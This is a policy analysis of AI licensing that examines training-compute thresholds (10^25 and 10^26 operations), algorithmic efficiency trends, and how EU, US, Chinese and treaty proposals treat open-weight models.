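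Regulators could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If developers could build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

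The thresholds in the state laws are also hard to change, whether to raise or lower them. Under the Illinois text, the state agency recommends updates, which the legislature would have to pass. The European Commission has the most freedom of these regulators because it can raise or lower the threshold or designate a single model.

The sponsors' main revision so far concerns state law. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would make federal law a minimum standard and let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Depending on its wording, the revised bill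 might let a state adopt a lower compute threshold or a real licensing requirement. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

### Designs closest to licensing

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release their systems, openly or otherwise, until they complied. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

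The bill sets no standard that a model has to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests, so the requirement is not quite a license. Officials could still delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, which could make the process feel like licensing to the developer. The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, which might include licenses.

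Another group of senators, led by Mitt Romney, had proposed an actual license in 2024. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would have needed a license before releasing such a model, and an evaluation would have determined whether they got one and how widely it let them share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open release, while a riskier one might have been available only to vetted customers.

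Romney and his colleagues followed this with a bill, S. 5616, in the last weeks of the previous U.S. Congress. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it expired when that Congress ended.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, relied more heavily on compute in the model bill it published in April 2024. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. The starting definitions of the lower three used compute, though the regulator could revise them. Systems below 10^24 operations were of low concern. From 10^24, developers had to register their training plans, and from 10^26 they needed a permit before training. The top tier was for systems with dangerous capabilities, whatever their compute. Developers of narrow systems such as self-driving cars could use a short form to get an exemption. Llama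 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have needed registration but no permit.

Chinese scholars have drafted two AI laws that do not base permit requirements on compute. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in 2023. It would have the government draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services, based on their importance and the harm they could do. Anyone developing or offering something on the list would need a permit, and everyone else would only file a record. The draft has no compute threshold and encourages open-source development. A later version adds tax benefits and reduced liability for open-source work.

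The second draft, which Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars published in 2024, does mention compute. It defines a category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, but it leaves regulators to set the level. Developers of critical AI would have extra safety duties such as regular risk assessments. This draft would also reduce liability for people who provide open-source AI free of charge. Neither draft is government policy, and China has not passed a general AI law.

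Some treaty proposals combine a license with a ban. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have national regulators license large training runs up to an international limit. Only a jointly run international laboratory could train models above the limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025 with far lower thresholds. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. The ban would apply to DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Even the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's worked examples, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, would need monitoring.

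### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The US threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU threshold of 10^25 make more sense when compared with GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The US threshold was five times that amount, above every model known at the time, so the executive order applied to the next generation. The EU threshold was about half of GPT-4's compute, so the strictest duties applied immediately to the leading existing model. No experiment has found that models become dangerous at either threshold.

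The two rules also influenced each other. CSIS reports that European negotiators used the executive order as a benchmark because they were writing their own frontier model rules at about the same time. American drafters then had a practical reason to keep 10^26, since companies already knew the figure. Hochul's amendment also shows how much a state could value matching another state's law.

In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's estimates (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On this count, the EU threshold, which is a tenth of the American one, covered around six times as many models. The real numbers are probably higher, because several leading companies don't publish enough for a reliable estimate.

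A fixed threshold also soon falls behind the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used for these runs was growing fourfold each year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The executive order's threshold was meant for future models in October 2023, but the first models on the CSIS list had passed it by February 2025. Legislators who copied the threshold after that were regulating models already on the market.

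### Why compute alone rarely triggers a license

National licensing proposals nearly always combine compute with other criteria. Romney's framework was also based on a model's capabilities or intended use, and the Center for AI Policy's bill exempted narrow systems and had a separate tier for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese draft that requires permits uses a list instead of compute.

Treaty drafters rely on compute more than lawmakers do because they want to stop certain models from being built, so they can't wait for test results. Governments that distrust each other may also find it easier to agree on a number than on a judgment about risk.

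This pattern fits Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements, but it doesn't prove that the argument persuaded legislators. CSIS found that the state proposals with the heaviest requirements failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law, and that companies opposed several of the stricter provisions. Companies would probably have opposed a license with a different trigger too. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing framework had no compute threshold, and it didn't become law either.

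## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

There is good evidence that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error. The evidence is weaker that lower error leads to greater capability, and that greater capability leads to greater risk. How much this matters depends on whether a compute threshold triggers a reporting requirement or a licensing requirement.

### From compute to prediction error

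A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Researchers who train many models with different amounts of compute find that loss falls along a regular curve. These curves, known as scaling laws, have roughly this form:

Loss ≈ floor + a × (training compute)^−b

The floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict every word someone will write. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to their results. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much compute cuts the error above the floor by about 11 percent, and doubling compute cuts it by about 3 percent.

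The scaling curve has no step at 10^26 or anywhere else. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations should predict text almost exactly as well as one trained with 9 × 10^25. A hundredfold difference in compute should produce a clear difference in prediction if both developers used similar methods. Heim and Koessler stress that scaling laws are observations about past models. The laws could stop holding if training methods changed, though they expected any such change to be gradual.

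### From prediction error to capability

Legislators worry about whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone grow a pathogen. Loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen data, doesn't capture those abilities directly, but it has tracked capability for years. Late in 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic shared internal measurements of loss across successive generations of their models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that as loss improved, the models also got better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss remained useful while many tests became obsolete.

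Particular abilities are harder to predict. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that still larger models did better again on some of those tasks. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how testers score them. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would think the model had improved suddenly.

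Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress by the leading models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that progress at 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

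A cumulative compute count would include o3's reinforcement learning, but scaling laws for pre-training don't show how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning compute adds. A more capable model can even use less training compute than a weaker one. According to one analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. The same analysis says training compute will probably rise again with GPT-6.

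### From capability to risk

The harm a capable model does depends heavily on its surroundings. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps the people who fix them. The same model is less dangerous in a country where companies install patches within days than in one where hospitals run unmaintained software. Heim and Koessler also mention how many people want to misuse AI and how able they are to do it. None of these factors depends on the number of operations used in training.

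Greater capability can both raise and lower the risk from accidents. People use a more capable model more widely and rely on it for more important work, so its failures matter more, but it may also fail less often. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it impossible to say which effect was larger.

Training compute is linked to risk through loss and capability, and each imperfect link weakens the overall correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.8 between compute and loss, between loss and capability, and between capability and risk. If these relationships are all linear and compute affects risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models.

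### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the relationship is too unstable to base regulation on. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she examined two years of scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits better data and training methods.

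These comparisons are of model size, though, and a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 because Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker's argument, because its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth as much compute.

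Llama 3 came out about seven months after Falcon 180B, so the comparison mainly shows how fast methods were improving. It is good evidence that a fixed compute threshold will become outdated, but weaker evidence that compute makes little difference among models of the same generation. A regulator looking for the most advanced models needs to know how much compute matters within a generation.

Hooker also points out that some risks grow with scale far below any legal threshold. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorize more rare training data, which can include private information. She thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so any compute threshold meant to catch new dangers is a guess. Meanwhile, models already in use escape scrutiny.

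Heim and Koessler reply that an initial filter doesn't need to measure risk, because closer study of the selected models then determines what the developer has to do. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, although a slightly smaller platform could easily pose greater risks.

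Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics written when GPT-4 was still a current model, adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 later became an exception, with less training compute than GPT-4.5. But a threshold set well below the leading models can still work as a filter despite a few such exceptions, because a model like GPT-5 only has to exceed the threshold to be selected.

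### What changes when the threshold triggers a license

It makes sense to set a compute threshold low when it is used as a filter, because testing can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, but nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below it under that rule. A low threshold will select many harmless models, which is acceptable as long as selection imposes little burden.

A licensing requirement delays every harmless model above the compute threshold until it has been reviewed. If 30 models exceed the threshold in a year, three of them turn out to be dangerous, and each review takes three months, the 27 harmless models are delayed by a total of 81 months. A legislature that switches from requiring reports to requiring licenses therefore has a reason to raise the threshold, even if its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

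If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year, it rises about 3.5 points in three months. In September 2026, only two points separated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI. The leading developer could easily lose its lead during a three-month review, unless its rivals had to wait just as long.

Some writers accept compute thresholds for reporting but reject them for heavier duties. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls them fine for the temporary purpose of getting a few large companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose costs on developers. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would allow heavier duties if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security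 for the weights, if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

A waiting period doesn't meet that last condition well. A company can relax its security after a good test result, but it can't recover the sales it lost during a three-month wait. The reply to Hooker therefore holds for licensing only if the agency can clear harmless models quickly, or if the threshold is high enough that few harmless models exceed it.

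### How many models exceed the thresholds

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models were trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The fullest public list, by Epoch AI, had 33 models above 10^25 as of mid-2025, plus 22 that Epoch thought were probably below but couldn't rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch didn't count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

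Many developers had published too little to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch estimated it for some models from their test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold. GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10^25 on the 2025 list, but by May 2026 it was one of three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 in Epoch's estimates. Estimates based on test scores also can't be used as evidence that compute tracks capability, because the method assumes that it does.

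Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. That is slightly faster than the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, and amounts to tenfold growth in about 17 months. The largest run Epoch knew of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations on November 30, 2026, when he objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that the threshold was about 100 times below leading models and could burden smaller developers. At fivefold annual growth, a threshold set at the level of the largest runs would be 100 times below them in less than three years.

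Forecasters expect the number of models above any fixed threshold to rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in its slowest scenario for 2030 and 528 in its fastest.

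The count by CSIS in May 2026 was well below Epoch's projection of about ten models above 10^26 by the start of the year. Companies may have trained fewer large models than expected, or trained them without publishing the details. If the median projection is right from now on, about 68 models a year will pass 10^26 between 2027 and 2030, which would give a licensing agency more than one application a week. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because they share a pre-training run, so an agency that licensed each new version separately would receive more applications.

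### How fast algorithms improve

While the largest runs grow, the compute needed for any given capability shrinks, because developers find better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to MIT CSAIL. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year. If the improvement were exactly threefold, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today at the American threshold of 10^26 operations by using 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is just above the European threshold of 10^25.

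Other estimates are similar or much higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The 2024 study covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025, included training after pre-training, and estimated 16- to 60-fold a year. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's two lead authors, has raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

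| Yearly improvement | Basis | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | The 2024 study, rounded | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 10^24 |
| 16× | Low end of the MIRI range | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60× | High end of the MIRI range | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 900, so a legislature could have little confidence in a schedule of falling thresholds written into law. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak because companies keep their compute secret, benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. In his 2024 paper, he also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. A critic argued that without this assumption the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

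Developers with larger training runs also seem to benefit more from algorithmic improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. For instance, Epoch AI reports that switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

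If this pattern holds, a developer with little compute gains less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the calculation extrapolates their results to 10^23. The experiments also didn't measure the effect of better data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress and which can help small developers too.

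### Should a threshold rise or fall?

Growth in training runs is a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better efficiency is a reason to lower it, because the same capability then takes less compute. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the largest runs grow fivefold each year, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, the threshold would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to stay at the same distance from the largest runs. To stay at the same level of capability, it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25, which is 225 times lower.

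A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss models that need far fewer operations to reach the capability that worried legislators.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If legislators mainly fear abilities that no model has shown before, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk this way. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the existence of stronger models doesn't make that ability safer. The threshold should then fall unless defenses improve.

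A compute threshold should rise if testing shows that the models above it are harmless. It might also rise if society gets better at withstanding attacks, or fall if more people try to carry them out.

Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of training compute, but they don't change how dangerous the resulting model is. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the 10^26 operations that cost about $70 million in 2024 would have cost about $32 million in 2026, and 10^25 would have cost about $3 million. Raising the threshold as chips get cheaper would spare small companies from regulation, but Heim and Koessler point out that society would be accepting more risk in exchange.

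### Who updates the threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware, but it gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

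Legislatures are even slower. If a legislature takes two years to pass an amendment, the largest training runs may grow 25-fold in the meantime. The advantage of a threshold set in statute is predictability, which matters more for a license than for a reporting duty because a company may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to chips before it applies for the license.

A threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest tying it to the compute used in the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of that amount. Hooker proposes a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures rather than compute alone. A relative threshold would keep the workload manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with about 68 a year that would pass a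 fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A relative threshold has its own problems, especially for a license to train. A developer would need to know the threshold before it started training, but a rival may have kept the largest run secret, and nobody can calculate a percentile of this year's models until the year is over. The agency could avoid this by publishing a figure each January based on the previous year's runs. A percentile also depends on which models the agency counts. The top 5 percent would be eight models out of 160 notable ones, or 800 out of 16,000 on a public website. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold as they learn more about the risks.

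A threshold that moves automatically with the frontier would also exempt models from regulation without anyone deciding they had become safe. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run and stands at 10^26 today, it will be 2.5 × 10^27 in two years at current growth. A new model with the same training compute and abilities as one that needs a license today would then not need one.

### Capability that the count misses

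Even a well-placed threshold covers only the capability that comes from a model's own training. Distillation is a common way to get capability from elsewhere, because most of the learning was already done in training the stronger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT, and Epoch AI reports that training it took about 3 percent of the compute used for BERT. Neither counting method for the EU threshold includes the teacher's training, so the count can be a poor guide to a distilled model's capability.

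Inference compute can also increase what a model can do without changing its training compute. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Longer reasoning has a similar effect, and so does what Ansari calls agentic scaffolding, in which a developer connects a model to tools and a lasting memory and lets it work in a loop. A developer applying for a license cannot give a single figure for inference compute, because the amount depends on how much later users are willing to spend.

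Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to have limits. They thought a small model was unlikely to skip several generations this way, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. They suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to leave room for future gains. This may add little burden if developers only have to report their models, but a licensing regime would have to review every model above 10^25 out of concern about what users might later get from it.

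A general compute threshold can also miss specialized biological models, which can be dangerous without being broadly capable. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so a general threshold at that level would have missed the whole field. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations to cover these models, but as of July 2024 only one had estimated training compute that high.

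Heim and Koessler doubt that lower thresholds would work well for tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools, and data quality matters more than it does for general models. Because such tools use about a hundredth as much compute as a general model, a threshold low enough to cover them would also apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but there too they found few studies of how capability grows with compute.

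## Open release as a ground for exemption or for extra scrutiny

A compute threshold does not account for abilities a model gets from outside its own training, or for who can access the model afterwards. Legislators can therefore add open release as a second criterion. Some would exempt open models from certain duties, some would ignore openness, and some would impose stricter requirements on open models than on closed ones. A law that mentions openness has to define it, and well-known models count as open under some existing definitions but not others.

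### What counts as open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, the release terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OSI doesn't require the data itself, because some of it may be private or belong to other people.

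Hardly any leading open model meets OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the data information OSI asks for. The standard can be met, since a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. But a law that adopted it would exempt almost none of the models people use most.

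Many developers publish their weights under restrictive terms. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid certain uses, and a company with more than 700 million monthly users must get separate permission from Meta. Some newer Chinese release terms also require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). These models are open-weight because anyone can download them, but they don't meet OSI's definition of open source.

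The EU AI Act's own test for open release requires terms that allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines rule out terms that limit a model to research, forbid redistribution, or require separate permission above a certain number of users. They allow proportionate safety restrictions, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

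A developer also fails the EU test if it makes money from the model itself. This includes charging for a copy, offering the model free to academics but not to businesses, and making access depend on a support contract. Selling optional services doesn't count if the model is fully usable without them, so a company that gives away its weights can probably still sell access to the same model on its own servers.

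| What the developer releases | OSI's definition | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data information, free and for any use | Met | Met |
| Weights, architecture and usage information, free and for any use, but nothing about the data | Not met | Met |
| The same, but very large companies need separate permission | Not met | Not met |
| Weights, code and data information for a fee, which buyers may then share | Can be met | Not met |

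The EU test is thus looser than OSI's about data and stricter about money.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that dividing AI systems into open and closed is too crude. They break a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a finished model), operational control and records, the application layer, and the people involved. They examine how opening each one affects four goals: safety, innovation and economic growth, democratic access and control, and national security. Opening a component can help one goal while harming another. For instance, publishing the weights lets independent researchers study a model, but it also lets a rival country use a model that was expensive to train.

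Nobel and colleagues complain that legislators mostly look at the weights and ignore the rest of a release, and that an all-or-nothing view of openness makes prohibition look like a natural option. In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) also treat openness as a matter of degree. They recommend assessing it with the Model Openness Framework, which grades a release by which components the developer has published.

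A licensing law can't use the whole matrix as its trigger, because developers need to know whether they must apply. Even with only three grades for each of eight components, there would be 3^8, or 6,561, possible kinds of release. But the matrix can help legislators choose the components that matter for a particular rule. If they want to exempt open models because outsiders can inspect them, their test should cover data and records as well as weights. If they are worried that nobody can recall a published model, the test need only cover the weights. The release terms hardly matter to that worry, because criminals will ignore them.

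An exemption therefore needs a narrow definition of openness, and a rule that adds scrutiny needs a broad one. A country with both rules could reasonably apply the extra scrutiny to a Llama model and deny it the exemption.

### Exempting open models

In the EU, the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers whose models pass the openness test are exempt from both duties, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either. These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. None of them is an exemption from licensing, because the EU doesn't require a license.

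The best argument for exempting open models is that publication already serves much of the duty's purpose. A company that wants to know how an open model behaves can test its own copy instead of relying on the developer's documents. Also, a university or volunteer group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for compliance.

Supporters of an exemption also argue that open models increase competition, and some market figures support them. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60 percent of the price. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August were open-weight. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate open models' share of the whole market.

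Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, even though more developers used them (79 percent, against 71 percent for closed models). Developers' most common complaints were about the cost of computing (27 percent) and about security, privacy or compliance (26 percent). Low prices may not last. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. However, other companies can host DeepSeek's open models and charge less, which they can't do with a closed model.

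The benefit to research is harder to quantify. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Nobel and colleagues cite a study of complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses about as well as leading proprietary models. But in a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out that an open system can still be out of reach for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it.

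These benefits are a better reason to exempt open models from paperwork than from a license. The EU's documentation duties have a threshold low enough to cover many small developers, and its exemption spares those that publish their models. A licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would already leave small developers out, so an exemption above it would mostly help wealthy companies that publish their weights.

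An agency also cannot tell from a model's openness whether the model is dangerous. The EU ends the exemption at systemic risk, but it presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the leading open models need surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold. Yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, about the same as xAI's closed model Grok 4, which took roughly 86 times as much compute by Epoch's more speculative estimate. Unless the Commission designated Kimi K2.5 individually, the model could keep the exemption while Grok 4 was subject to the full set of duties.

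### Treating open and closed models alike

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The federal FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would too.

The argument for neutrality is that a law meant to prevent harm should apply equally however a model is released. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers the same damage whether the attacker downloaded the model or paid for access to it. A neutral law also needs no definition of open source, so developers can't argue about whether their release terms qualify or publish a few extra files to move into a more lenient category.

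Neutrality also suits a government that doesn't yet know which kind of release is riskier. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, reported that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

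A duty that applies equally to everyone can be easy for a closed developer and impossible for an open one. Both can test a model before release. After release, a closed developer can watch how customers use the model, suspend an account, correct a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. An open developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Nobel and colleagues argue that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have imposed safety certifications and post-release duties that open-weight frontier models could not satisfy. They count it among proposals that would in practice have ruled out open release of some frontier models.

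This problem is worse with a license than with a reporting duty. If a licensing agency required every applicant to show that it can detect misuse and switch its model off, no open-weight model could get a license, even though the condition doesn't mention openness. The legislature could avoid this by using only conditions that a developer can meet before release, such as capability tests and security for the weights during development, but it would lose some of its best ways to control closed models. It could instead apply the post-release duties only to closed models, but then closed developers would have grounds to complain that the law wasn't neutral.

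### Demanding more of open models

A government might hold open models to a higher standard because it can't reverse their release. Jason Matheny's worry about rival countries is a related reason. The EU AI Act includes a mild form of this reasoning. One of its recitals stresses the value of early notification when a developer plans to release a systemic-risk model openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

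Reversibility matters even if an agency thinks an open and a closed model are equally likely to be dangerous, as a simple calculation shows.

Expected harm = chance that testing missed a danger × harm per month × months until the harm stops

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that testers missed a dangerous ability that would cause $200 million of damage a month. If the developer of a closed model notices the damage and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million. If the weights are public and the damage continues for a year, until potential victims have improved their defenses, the expected harm is $120 million. An agency that wanted the expected benefits to exceed the expected harm would have to demand $110 million more in benefits from the open release.

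The calculation leaves out some benefits of openness. Defenders can use the published model too, and they may find its weaknesses sooner. The benefits of an open release also can't be withdrawn, so users keep the model if its developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices. But these points don't remove the asymmetry when the missed ability is mainly useful for attack.

Safeguards built into the model are a weaker argument for leniency because people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent them, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, notes. A licensing agency would therefore have to judge an open model by its underlying abilities. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, training versions of it to be as capable as possible in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than the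 company's closed model o3, and OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one model and comes from a company that wanted to release it.

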